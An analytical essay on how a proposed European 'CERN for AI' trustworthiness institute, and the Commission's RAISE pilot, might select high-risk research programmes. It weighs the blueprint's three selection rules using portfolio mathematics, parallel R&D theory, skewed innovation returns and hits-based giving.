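# Choosing high-risk, high-payoff research programmes for a publicly funded AI trustworthiness institute

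## The proposal and its three selection rules

A publicly funded AI trustworthiness institute is a research organisation that studies how people can rely on artificial intelligence with good reason. AI is trustworthy when someone can establish its reliability, safety and limits well enough to justify relying on it. Good average performance is not enough. A model may answer most medical questions correctly, but a hospital also needs to know beforehand which ones it will get wrong, and even the model's makers may be unable to tell.

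In Europe the idea is called "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory that twelve European countries founded in 1954. Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission (the European Union's executive arm), gave it political weight in 2024 by proposing a European AI Research Council modelled on CERN. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has since published two reports on what such an institute could look like: a case for building it (2024) and an institutional blueprint (2025). The blueprint contains a short set of rules for choosing research programmes.

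Choosing these programmes is hard. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, describes trustworthy AI as an unsolved scientific problem, so any sufficiently ambitious approach carries a real risk of failure. No approach has worked yet, so a funder has no proven one to pick. Computing power is also scarce, because testing an idea on large models takes thousands of expensive chips that other teams cannot use at the same time. Programmes of the kind the blueprint proposes run for five to seven years, so the institute has to commit much of its money before it learns whether it chose well.

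### The 2024 case for several bets at once

Juijn and colleagues suggest running 3 to 10 work programmes in parallel, because nobody knows which approach will succeed. The institute's leadership would divide the computing power among them. A programme here is a funded line of research with one goal, one leader and a fixed term, usually made up of several projects. The programmes that a funder backs at the same time form its portfolio. The funder judges the portfolio by its total result, so a programme's failure does not by itself mean that funding it was a mistake.

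They argue for public money on the grounds that most private firms cannot risk an untried approach and instead copy each other's strategies, so the whole industry moves "along the path of least resistance". If the common approach has a flaw, all of these firms run into it together. In such a correlated failure, several programmes fail at the same time because they rest on the same mistaken assumption. A public portfolio would insure against this only if its own programmes rest on different assumptions, and funding ten programmes does not guarantee that they do.

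Juijn and colleagues sketch four possible directions:

- systems that combine neural networks with explicit logical reasoning;
- AI that is safe by design, using formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system meets a stated specification (the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, had already put £59 million into this);
- "bounded" systems that imitate human reasoning, so that their behaviour stays predictable;
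- interpretability, which is research that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings.

These examples fit the claim of neglect rather loosely. The proposal's example for the first direction is AlphaGeometry 2, a Google DeepMind system, and its example for interpretability is work by Anthropic, another leading AI company, so industry was evidently active in both fields in 2024. According to the proposal, further progress in interpretability also seems to need large amounts of computing power. That explains why a university would struggle to do the work, but not why Anthropic would leave it undone.

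The authors estimate that the institute would cost €30–35 billion over three years. Their itemised costs add up to €31.5 billion: €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", €5 billion for the connections between them, €6.5 billion for buildings, cooling and other physical infrastructure, €1.5 billion for energy, €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff and €1 billion for other operations. More than three quarters of the money would go into computing hardware and physical infrastructure. The sum is this large partly because the authors wanted infrastructure competitive with the leading companies by 2026, and partly because the institute would pursue its bets at the same time. It could pursue them one after another with fewer chips, but the authors argue that Europe would then be too slow to catch up.

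The chips would be spread across at most five campuses. By the proposal's estimate, one campus with 40,000 superchips could train systems on the scale of those the leading companies were developing at the time. Five programmes could have a campus each, while ten sharing equally would get half a campus each, or 20,000 superchips. Adding programmes would therefore leave fewer chips for each one unless the budget grew in proportion.

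Juijn and colleagues also partly address the fear of wasting tens of billions. If the research fails, the institute can rent its machines to companies and academics who are short of computing power. This would recover some of the cost, though chips lose value as newer ones arrive, and it would not recover the €4.5 billion spent on people.

### The 2025 blueprint

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) turns this case into a design for an organisation. It starts from the ARPA-type agency, a public funder modelled on the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (now DARPA), which created the precursor of the internet. The central figure is the programme director, who proposes a programme, picks its teams and can redirect its money during the work. Each programme has a fixed term and review points, which are dates set in advance when the agency continues, changes or stops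 it.

The authors chose this model because it is designed to tolerate failure. Former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had recommended it in his report on European competitiveness. The authors also cite his point that the EU's main instrument for early-stage technologies had €256 million for 2024, while DARPA had $4.1 billion.

The proposal departs from the ARPA model in one respect, by adding in-house research groups for some work. ARPA-type agencies stay flexible by paying outside teams instead of hiring their own researchers. Petropoulos and colleagues think this is unsuitable for research with possible offensive uses, such as AI for cybersecurity, and for work that needs one team to stay together for years, such as building large models. The in-house groups for these cases are modelled on the focused research organisation, a full-time team devoted to one specific challenge. The blueprint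 also sets out an approval procedure that a programme director must pass before receiving full freedom.

Petropoulos and colleagues present all this as a starting point after five months of research and acknowledge that there is little literature on institutional design for advanced AI.

### The three rules

Programme selection, in the blueprint's wording, "could be guided by high-level principles, including" three:

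1. *Mission alignment.* A programme should serve the institute's mission directly. It can do so by advancing "the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" or by speeding up the arrival of AI applications that benefit society. General-purpose AI means systems that handle many different tasks without special retraining.
2. *Big bets.* Programmes "should aim for transformative outcomes". If only 10% of them, "or some similarly small fraction", succeed, this should still be enough, because the effect of those few would be so large.
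3. *Additional impact.* A programme should take on problems "unlikely to be pursued by academia, industry, or other sectors" unless the institute takes the lead.

A big bet is a programme that will probably miss its goal but would have a very large effect if it succeeded. Petropoulos and colleagues introduce the 10% figure "as an example" and cite no agency's record to support it, so it should not be read as an estimate of how many programmes would succeed. It also fits poorly with the portfolio in the 2024 report, since 10% of ten programmes is one and 10% of three is less than one. Whether one success would justify nine failures depends on how large its benefit is compared with the cost of all ten programmes.

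Additional impact is the difference between what happens with the institute's money and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so a funder has to rely on indirect signs of impact. The usual sign is neglect, meaning that an area gets little work from academia, industry or other funders relative to its importance. But funding a neglected area may change little if researchers avoid it because they have good reason to think it hopeless. Money can also have additional impact in a crowded field, if the field lacks an expensive experiment that only a large public body would pay for.

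The rules are also hard to reconcile with one of the blueprint's basic requirements, that the institute improve Europe's competitiveness and security "from day one", because most high-risk programmes fail and those that succeed take years to pay off. Two of the rules can also conflict with each other. Mission alignment admits useful applications, but companies often have the strongest reason to invest in these, which makes additional impact hardest to show. Petropoulos and colleagues do not say which rule should take priority in such a case, or how to rank two programmes that satisfy all three.

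### Four focus areas and a minimum for foundations

The blueprint sorts possible programmes into four focus areas, and a single programme may belong to more than one of them.

| Focus area | What its programmes would do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Study the science behind general-purpose AI to make it more robust, reliable and transparent | Neural networks with mathematical guarantees on their outputs |
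| Scaling | Build the methods that improve trustworthiness into large models and datasets | A large general-purpose model for sectors where accountability is critical |
| Applied | Develop market-ready systems for societal problems | AI that manages a continental power grid running entirely on renewable energy |
| Hardware | Create the physical infrastructure for responsible AI | Tamper-resistant chip features that help verify how people use AI hardware |

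The authors expect progress in each area to help the others. Better hardware makes new algorithms practical, the scaling programmes turn those algorithms into large systems, and the applied programmes build on those systems. An applied success in materials science might in turn lead to better hardware.

Some of the examples might not meet the rule of additional impact. One scaling programme would assemble a privacy-protected dataset of European health records, but according to a footnote, it overlaps significantly with the European Health Data Space, which already exists. The authors therefore present it as the sort of programme the institute should pursue, rather than as a direct recommendation. But if the rule is to have any force, such an overlap should count against a programme early on.

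The institute should commit at least 25% of its resources, counting both computing power and staff costs, to foundational programmes, the only area with a guaranteed share. Without this commitment, resources "might naturally drift toward quick wins and immediate applications". Based on the 2024 cost estimate, the minimum would be 50,000 superchips and about €1.1 billion in staff costs over three years. Since there are four areas, 25% is an equal share, and the leadership could choose to allocate more. The minimum protects foundational research but does not require it to be bold, so a cautious interpretability programme would count towards it as fully as a daring one.

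### What became of the proposal: RAISE

The Commission responded with the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which it prepared for in *A European Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Science* (2025). While the Commission was still gathering views on that strategy, the think tank Centre for Future Generations tried to get its rules adopted. In its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI*, it asked that RAISE select programmes by two principles: big bets and a focus on areas that academia and industry are unlikely to pursue. It also asked for a central research hub alongside ARPA-style programmes across Europe, and for independence from the Commission so that RAISE could pay competitive wages. To show that companies underinvest in trustworthiness, it cited its own earlier report, according to which the AI industry spends about 2% of its research budget on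 safety and other industries spend 50–90%. That comparison depends heavily on what counts as safety research.

The Commission launched RAISE in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025 as a pilot with €107 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. CEPIS's *EU Launches €107 Million RAISE Pilot to Boost AI-Driven Scientific Research* also lists €600 million for access to "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres that the EU plans to build, and €75 million for research networks and doctoral training. The three sums total less than €0.8 billion, about a fortieth of the Centre for Future Generations' estimate. The Commission also plans to double Horizon Europe's yearly spending on AI to over €3 billion, but that money is for the whole research programme.

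The pilot also differs in purpose, since it is not built around research on trustworthiness, though it does not exclude it. EUbusiness' *EU launches Resource for AI Science in Europe* reports that research commissioner Ekaterina Zaharieva spoke at the launch of "starting a community to promote scientific excellence" and of challenges in health and climate. One of the pilot's calls for proposals, the European Commission's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science*, funds a network of laboratories that use AI in materials science. It expects them to cooperate with a separate network on "Science for AI", which could include research on trustworthiness.

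In June 2026 RAISE was still in its pilot phase. era.gv.at's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026) described it as a "virtual institute" for both AI in science and the science of AI, and the Commission was accepting applications for the advisory board until 4 September. At a summit in Dublin in October, the Commission opened a scheme for donations in kind, such as computing capacity, software licences and access to models. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* names the first donors, including Nvidia, Google DeepMind, the French AI company Mistral and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The scientific publisher Frontiers, for example, pledged data services and publication grants worth €1.6 million (*Frontiers pledges €1.6 million worth of support*, 2026). The RAISE Hub also launched in October, and EGI's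 *RAISE Hub* (2026) describes it as a single place for researchers to find data, expertise and computing power.

The supply of that computing power is uncertain. In November 2026, Arab 48's *قمة أوروبية تبحث تحديات الذكاء الاصطناعي واستثمارات بـ500 مليار يورو* (2026), citing Reuters and Le Monde, reported that a dispute among member states over the 2028–2034 EU budget was delaying the plan for seven gigafactories, which needs some €30 billion of public and private money. The Commission intends to expand RAISE under the same budget.

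### Whether RAISE is a CERN for AI

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, chair and deputy chair of the board of CAIRNE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, accuse the Commission in Science|Business of playing with words by attaching the name of a widely supported idea to something else. They attribute CERN's success to six features. It rests on an international treaty. It is independent of industry, single governments and bodies such as the Commission, and takes only public money. Each member country sends a scientific and a political delegate to its governing body. Its funding is large and secure for decades. It has one physical site. Researchers come for a time and then take what they have learned back to their home institutions.

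The critics are right on several of these points. RAISE is a virtual institute with no site, and as a pilot that funds research through calls, it lacks CERN's long-term security. It also invites contributions from companies, whose influence CERN's founders kept out. The EU's own website for researchers has made the comparison with CERN too. EURAXESS's *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) called RAISE a virtual institute "envisioned as a 'CERN for AI'".

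The Centre for Future Generations' design would not pass this test either, because Petropoulos and colleagues would establish their institute as a Joint Undertaking under existing EU law and accept money from private partners. The Centre has a different criticism of RAISE, warning in its press release on *the RAISE trilemma* that without focus the initiative "could end up being everything and nothing at once". This criticism is more relevant to choosing programmes, because an institute with a treaty and a campus could still spread its money too thinly.

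The Commission argues that RAISE is meant to start small. According to the European Commission's *Commission launches Resource for AI Science in Europe*, it will grow in phases to keep up with fast changes in technology and in scientists' needs. That is sensible, because a large purchase of chips in 2025 would have fixed many decisions early. On the gifts from industry, Zaharieva said in October 2026 that Europe can only achieve its ambition for AI in science by combining the strengths of researchers, companies and other partners. These are reasonable grounds for a programme that spreads AI tools among scientists, but they do not answer the objection that the Commission borrowed CERN's name for it.

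Von der Leyen has meanwhile moved away from the aim behind the 2024 report. In her State of the Union address of September 2026, she said that Europe need not develop the frontier technology itself to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means*, call this a major shift from the year before. The AI measures in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) are talks with the leading laboratories about pacing frontier development, work with partner countries on evaluating models, and support for industrial AI in sectors such as health and transport. They do not include a central research institute. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, had warned that catching up would become more expensive the longer the EU waited. That warning carries less weight with a Commission that no longer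 thinks Europe has to lead. The case for trustworthiness research does not depend on Europe leading at the frontier, and an institute with a much smaller budget would need rules for choosing programmes even more.

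## Theory: when a few successes can pay for many failures

A funder can lose money on most of its projects and still gain overall if the successes are large enough. Venture capital firms, which invest in young companies, rely on this principle, and the blueprint's rule on big bets applies it to research. Whether it suits an institute with a few very expensive programmes depends on how independent the programmes are, how early the institute can recognise a failure and how much computing power each programme needs.

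### Expected value

If a programme costs c and brings a benefit B with probability p, and otherwise brings nothing, its expected benefit is p × B, and it pays on average when p × B is greater than c. At the blueprint's illustrative 10% chance of success, B has to be more than ten times c. If ten programmes shared the €31.5 billion of the 2024 estimate equally, each would cost €3.15 billion, and a success would have to be worth more than €31.5 billion to Europe, which is less than 0.2% of the EU's annual GDP. A breakthrough in trustworthy AI could plausibly be worth that much, although any figure for B is a guess.

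A success rate of 10% would be low by industry standards. *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation* (Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, 2000) cites data that the economist Edwin Mansfield and his students collected on research projects in 16 chemical, pharmaceutical, electronics and petroleum companies. On average, 57% of the projects met their technical goals. Of these, 65% reached the market, and 74% of the marketed ones earned an adequate return, so about 27% of all projects succeeded financially. The blueprint refers to programmes that "meet their goal", so 57% is the closer comparison.

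This calculation does not depend on the number of programmes. If one programme with p = 10% is worth its cost on average, so are a hundred, as long as each success brings its full benefit. The number does change the risk that every programme fails.

### The chance of at least one success

Each programme fails with probability 1 − p. If the programmes are independent, meaning that one failure does not make another more likely, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

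| Chance of success per programme | 3 programmes | 5 programmes | 10 programmes | Programmes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 59 |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 29 |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 89% | 14 |

If each programme has a 10% chance of success, the smallest portfolio in the 2024 report has a 27% chance of producing at least one success and the largest has a 65% chance. To reach 95%, the institute would need 29 programmes, almost three times its planned maximum. Ten programmes produce one success on average, but they have a 35% chance of producing none, a 39% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more. Doubling each programme's chance of success helps about as much as doubling the number of programmes, since ten programmes at 20% have an 89% chance of at least one success and twenty at 10% have an 88% chance.

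How large B must be depends on whether a second success adds any value. If ten programmes look for ten routes to the same result, one success may be enough, and the expected benefit is then 65% of B. The programmes together have to earn back €31.5 billion, so B has to exceed €48 billion. The tenth programme raises the chance of at least one success by only 3.9 percentage points, so it pays for itself only if B exceeds €81 billion. If the programmes solve different problems, their benefits add up and the original threshold of €31.5 billion for B applies. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, likewise finds that the case for running many projects at once is stronger when their results differ enough for additional successes to have value.

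### Correlated failure

These figures are too high if programmes share an assumption that could be wrong. Suppose all ten programmes rely on one assumption that has a 50% chance of being false. They all fail if it is false, and each independently has a 20% chance of success if it is true. Each programme still has a 10% chance overall (half of 20%), so nobody who examined the programmes one by one would notice a difference. But the chance of at least one success is now ½ × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 45%, and adding more programmes that rely on the same assumption could not raise it above 50%.

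A formal verification project and a project on neural networks with mathematical guarantees might have different teams and methods, but both need someone to state in mathematical terms what the system must never do. If nobody can do this for a general-purpose model, both will fail.

The institute can reduce the problem by spreading its programmes over several independent assumptions. With the same probabilities, ten programmes give the following results:

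| Independent assumptions behind ten programmes | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 (all ten share it) | 45% |
| 2 (five programmes each) | 56% |
| 5 (two programmes each) | 63% |
| 10 (one programme each) | 65% |

Most of the gain comes from adding a second assumption. Seven programmes spread over two assumptions have a 47% chance, slightly better than ten that share one, and they cost 30% less. Assumptions overlap less neatly in a real portfolio, so nobody can calculate its exact figure. The institute could still ask each programme director to list what has to be true for the programme to work, and then compare the lists.

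Scherer gives a similar warning from a simulation in which each research project is a dart thrown at a board of 100 possible payoffs. A second dart in the same cell earns nothing. He assumes the throws are independent, but notes that a single organisation may favour certain broad technical approaches. Its darts would then land in the same cells more often, and the average payoff would fall. A central institute with one leadership and one campus culture runs this risk. If it hires its researchers from private AI companies, it could also import the assumptions those companies share.

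### Running research paths in parallel and dropping the losers

Funders backed several routes to the same goal long before economists had a theory of the practice. In 1942 the US defence authorities supported five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb, each with an expected cost of about $100 million, and took four of them into production. Scherer recounts that the authorities' ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. If they had backed only the favourite, their choice would have depended heavily on the month they made it.

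The economist Richard Nelson modelled this practice mathematically while working at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) concluded that parallel projects may be most efficient in the early, cheaper stages of development. His 1961 journal article illustrates the model with a fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, after which tests show whether the design is good or poor. A good design, which has a 40% probability, needs another $50 million and 20 months, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can build several prototypes at once, continue with a good one if there is one, and drop the rest.

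Building two prototypes is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second raises the chance of finding a good design from 40% to 64%. Each further prototype saves less time and adds to the total cost. Nelson assumed that a month's delay costs the Air Force $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best choice.

Scherer points out that Nelson left out an obvious alternative, which is to build prototypes one after another and stop at the first good design. With a limit of three prototypes, this costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes longer than all of them. The table compares the plans under Nelson's assumptions.

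| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including $1 million per month of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two in parallel | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three in parallel | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Five in parallel | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $146.2 million |
| Up to three in series | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

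Whether an institute should run its programmes in parallel therefore depends on how much delay matters. In the aircraft example, building two prototypes in parallel is better than building them one after the other once a month's delay costs more than about $0.5 million. Juijn and colleagues wanted Europe to catch up with the leading companies, so delay mattered a great deal to them. It matters less to a Commission that no longer aims to lead at the frontier, which makes running programmes one after another more attractive, unless trustworthiness is urgent for some other reason, such as how fast hospitals and public services adopt AI.

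The institute can take a middle course and start projects in waves. In an example from 1966 that Scherer summarises, each project has a 5% chance of success and the funder wants a 95% chance of at least one success within six periods. The cheapest plan starts 6 projects in the first period and, as long as none has succeeded, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 in the periods that follow. Scherer's later calculations, for projects with a 1% chance, show that spreading trials over two periods instead of one raises the net benefit substantially, while a third or fourth period adds little. The case for waves is even stronger when researchers can learn from earlier failures.

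Two full waves of five-to-seven-year programmes would take more than a decade, so the institute would have to learn from review points instead.

### What a review point is worth

Building parallel prototypes pays off in the fighter model because a $10 million test gives reliable information about a decision worth $50 million or more. If the tests gave no information, each extra prototype would add $10 million without changing the expected cost or time of the remaining work. Nelson therefore recommends parallel paths most clearly when the Air Force seeks a large advance, does not know which option is best, and can build prototypes for a small part of the total cost.

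By the same reasoning, stopping research programmes early is valuable because the money saved can fund others. Suppose that each programme has a success probability of p = 10% and spends 20% of its budget before its first review, and that the review correctly identifies half of the programmes that will fail. The institute stops those and saves the remaining 80% of their budgets. A programme then costs 64% of its full budget on average, so the money for ten complete programmes can start 15. The chance of at least one success rises from 65% to 79%.

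Reviewers also make mistakes. If they stop one in five of the programmes that would have succeeded, the institute can start 16 programmes on the same budget and the chance is about 74%, still a clear improvement. But if the review is no better than tossing a coin, it stops half of the successes along with half of the failures, and the chance drops to 56%. The institute would then do better to let every programme run to the end.

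The atomic bomb project is an example of the difficulty. In December 1941, the authorities considered separating uranium in centrifuges one of the best methods of producing material for a bomb. The engineering proved intractable, and they cancelled the planned production plant in November 1942. This was probably the right decision for a wartime project, since other methods delivered the material. Yet poorer countries later came to prefer the centrifuge. Reviewers can only judge whether an approach will work within the time and money available. A trustworthiness institute that stops a programme should therefore keep the results in case the approach becomes feasible later.

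Being able to stop a programme is also valuable because the decision can wait. *Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) describes how a manager can continue two or more approaches until a clear choice is possible. This gives the manager better information, keeps options open and hedges against a bad result. The drawback is that the weaker approach keeps using money and staff in the meantime. This drawback is serious for computing power, because chips assigned to a doubtful programme are unavailable to a promising one.

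### Skewed returns

Real successes differ enormously in value, although we have so far assumed that they are all worth the same. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight sets of data on inventions and innovations from companies and universities. The most valuable 10% of cases produced between 48% and 93% of the total return, depending on the data set. They conclude that the economic failure of many projects is no reason to judge a technology programme harshly, because the few big successes are what count.

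The companion paper by Scherer and colleagues gives the results for each type of innovation:

| Data | Share of total value in the top 10% |
|---|---|
| Patents licensed by six US research universities | 92–93% |
| German patents kept in force for their full term | 88% |
| Patents licensed by Harvard University | 84% |
| Start-up companies backed by venture capital (two samples) | 59% and 62% |
| New drugs introduced in the US (two samples) | 48% and 55% |

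These figures support the idea of big bets, with two reservations. First, they cover only inventions that had already passed some test. The drugs had reached the market, and the German patents were valuable enough for their owners to pay renewal fees until they expired in 1995. Second, the figures measure private profit. Much of the benefit of trustworthy AI would go to people who never pay the inventor, such as patients whose hospital avoids a dangerous error, and nobody knows whether such benefits are distributed in the same way.

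A funder can normally reduce its risk by averaging over more projects, but when returns are highly skewed it needs many more of them. For a programme that succeeds with a probability of 10%, the standard deviation of the return, a measure of how widely it varies, is three times the average return. Averaging over n independent programmes divides this ratio by the square root of n. With ten programmes, the standard deviation is still 95% of the average, and the institute would need 144 programmes to bring it down to 25%. It would need even more if successes also differed in size, as they do in the eight data sets.

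For some distributions of value, funding more projects does not make the average return more predictable. In the Pareto distribution, a common model of extreme inequality, the number of innovations worth at least V is proportional to V^−a. The smaller a is, the more of the total value comes from the largest innovations. If a is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average, and a single extremely valuable innovation can change the result of even a huge portfolio. Scherer and colleagues estimated a for roughly the most valuable quarter of each data set and found values below 1 in all but the drug data.

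The Pareto distribution does not fit the data as a whole very well, however. Scherer (1996), in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, found that profits are closer to a log normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve. This distribution has a finite average, so a portfolio's average payoff does settle as the portfolio grows, but very slowly. In Scherer's dart simulation, he generated 40 boards of 100 payoffs each, all from the same log normal distribution. The largest payoff on a board ranged from $58,010 to $1,065,124. The results of a portfolio of three to ten programmes would vary far more, so they would be weak evidence of whether the institute had chosen well.

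Large winners also do not prove that a portfolio is good. Scherer and colleagues followed 110 American technology companies that first sold shares to the public between 1983 and 1986. An investor who set aside $1,000 for each would have had $534,580 at the end of 1995. The three best-known successes among the survivors, Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen, made up 39% of this, and the investment in Adobe alone had grown 78-fold. The same $110,000 invested in the general Nasdaq index would have grown to $501,908, so the whole portfolio did only slightly better than the market. Without those three companies, the investor would have ended about a third below the index. An institute with one spectacular success still has to show that its whole portfolio did better than ordinary research funding.

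### More programmes or larger ones

If five programmes each have 40,000 superchips and a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. Ten programmes with half as many chips each would match this on the same budget if each had at least a 5.1% chance. Splitting therefore helps when halving the chips reduces a programme's chance by less than about half. If the chance falls from 10% to 3%, because the smaller programmes can no longer run the decisive experiment, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is only 26%. Three programmes with 67,000 superchips each would need a 16% chance each to match the five.

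Juijn and colleagues believe that AI research works better at a large scale. They cite extensive research showing that larger models trained on more data perform better, and both take more computing power. They consider it unrealistic for one European language project to develop competitive models with less than €100 million spread over 16 countries. They see a large investment as the conservative option, because a project that is too small will probably produce an inferior model that hardly anyone uses. They draw a curve on which only a big institute earns a positive return, though they say its numbers are only illustrative.

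Their argument applies to individual programmes as much as to the institute. A well-funded institute that divides its machines among ten programmes may leave each with too few to succeed. But the argument is mainly about models that compete for customers. A programme that tests whether a method of explaining a model's behaviour is reliable needs only a model large enough to show that behaviour, and it may be able to use one that somebody else has trained. A mathematical programme on specifications may need few chips for years. Dividing the machines equally is therefore unlikely to be the best choice.

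In Scherer's dart simulation, the best number of throws also depends on the cost of each one. When a throw costs $4,000 or less, the average net payoff keeps rising up to at least 100 throws. When the cost is close to the break-even point, the best number is between 15 and 40. Expensive research should therefore have a smaller portfolio. Programmes at the scale of a large AI laboratory are about as expensive as research trials get, but even 15 is more than the institute's maximum of ten.

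The institute could ease the conflict by following Nelson's model, starting many programmes small and enlarging only a few. It could give ten programmes 5,000 superchips each and keep the other 150,000 for the three or so that do well at their first review. It could rent out this reserve until the reviews. Even 5,000 superchips is about the most that EU funding rules allowed a single public AI supercomputer to buy in 2024, and Juijn and colleagues estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster equivalent to 2,000 to 5,000 chips of the newer generation.

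The plan depends on small tests predicting large results. They often do for a model's general performance, which is why companies use small training runs to plan large ones. It is less certain that they do for trustworthiness. Petropoulos and colleagues cite OpenAI's admission that current safety techniques "won't scale" to much more powerful systems. A method could pass every test on a small model and fail on a large one. If small tests don't predict large results, the early review is close to the coin toss described above, and the institute should back fewer programmes at full size. The institute could check this by testing the same method on models of several sizes before it commits the reserve.

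### Hits-based giving and the excuse for failure

The best-known defence of this way of spending money is "Hits-based Giving", a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He compares two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, and Karnofsky regards them as equally good. He is willing to support work that is more than 90% likely to fail if its expected value is high enough. At an Open Philanthropy event (2017), he described a philanthropist who makes ten big bets, of which nine fail "miserably and even comically" and one does enough good to justify all ten. As in the blueprint, these figures are illustrative and do not come from a record of past grants.

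Karnofsky's historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for research on farming in poor countries that led to the Green Revolution, the large rise in harvests that many people credit with preventing mass starvation. They also include Katharine McCormick, who alone funded crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. He concedes that he may be looking only at the successes, and asks how many projects failed for each one. He responds that these donors would have been on any short list of prominent philanthropists interested in their subjects, so he did not pick them from a vast crowd. That reduces the concern somewhat, but it does not establish how many projects failed.

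He draws conclusions that would trouble most public funders. A donor looking for hits should not demand strong evidence in advance, defer to expert opinion or expect to justify every decision fully in writing. Only a few people should decide, because a compromise among many is unlikely to produce an extraordinary choice. The blueprint's programme directors have a similar freedom, though only after passing an approval procedure.

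Such reasoning can excuse any failure. If a funder announces that nine out of ten programmes will fail, one programme's failure doesn't count against the funder. Even the failure of all ten is weak evidence, because it would happen 35% of the time if the funder's estimate of a 10% success rate were right. Suppose an observer thinks the true success rate is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. After ten failures, the observer should put the probability of the lower rate at 72%, which is not conclusive. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of seeing only failures doesn't fall below 5% until 29 programmes have finished. An institute with ten programmes of five to seven years could defend itself in this way for well over a decade.

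Karnofsky replies that a "hits-based mentality" differs from arrogance in ways that others can observe. A funder with this mentality is open about how uncertain it is, works hard to understand the case against its own ideas, and does not deceive or coerce people to achieve its goals. He also wants the funder to publish the main arguments for and against a grant, along with the assumptions and process behind the decision, even if readers remain unconvinced.

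These are good standards for exposing a careless funder, but they would not expose a careful one that is consistently wrong. That requires counting how many of its projects succeed. *How many hits does hits-based giving get*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considered the approach plausible and proposed a study to count its successes. A trustworthiness institute can also test itself before its programmes end. Each director could state beforehand what the programme should have shown after one, two and three years, and how likely that is. Ten programmes with several such predictions each would give dozens of results within a few years, enough to reveal whether the leadership is regularly too optimistic. The predictions would need a real chance of failing, because near-certain ones would not test the directors' judgment.

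Karnofsky's argument applies only partly to a public institute. He argues that philanthropists should take risks partly because, unlike governments, they don't have to justify their work to a wide audience. A public institute would have to create some of that freedom by agreeing with its member countries in advance how many failures they should expect.

### When the chance of total failure matters

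Judged by expected value, a certain benefit and a gamble with the same average benefit are equally good. This indifference to risk is reasonable for the EU if we consider only the money. The €31.5 billion comes to about €70 over three years for each of the EU's roughly 450 million inhabitants. Losing all of it would be a waste but would ruin nobody, and the EU funds thousands of other projects whose results do not depend on this one.

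The institute's problem cannot be spread in this way, because if nobody finds out how to make AI trustworthy, everyone who relies on it is affected at the same time. The first solution would be worth far more than the second, so the institute should care about its chance of producing at least one as well as about the average number of successes. It should accept a somewhat lower average in return for programmes that rest on different assumptions.

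A programme's value also depends on what other researchers achieve. Suppose the approach common in industry has a 50% chance of working. A public programme that can succeed only if industry's approach also succeeds does not raise the chance that somebody solves the problem, however good its own prospects look. An independent programme with a 10% chance of success raises that chance by five percentage points, because industry would have failed in half the cases where the programme succeeds. A public body that wants insurance against industry's failure can therefore do better by funding the programme that is less likely to succeed.

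Total failure would also threaten the institute. If it runs three programmes that each have a 10% chance of success, there is a 73% chance that it will have no success to show when the member countries decide on further funding. They might close it just as its researchers had learned enough to choose better. The institute can reduce this risk by including some safer programmes. Suppose it replaces two of ten big bets with programmes that cost the same, have a 50% chance of success and bring a fifth of the benefit. The expected value stays the same, and the chance of having nothing to show falls from 35% to 11%. But the chance of at least one transformative success also falls, from 65% to 57%. The safer mix is worth choosing if a run of failures would lead the member countries to withdraw. If they have committed their money for long enough to fund a second round of programmes, the institute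 can keep all ten big bets.

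## Theory: what academia and industry leave undone

A programme can reach its goal and still add almost nothing if a company would have published the same result a few months later. The blueprint's third rule is therefore to choose problems that academia and industry are unlikely to pursue. Economists have several explanations for why useful research goes undone, and these lead to different choices of programme.

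### Results that companies cannot sell

A company invests in research when it expects to earn more than it spends, regardless of what others gain. Suppose a project costs €100 million and produces €160 million in benefits to society, of which the company can collect €80 million. The company turns it down, although society would gain €60 million overall.

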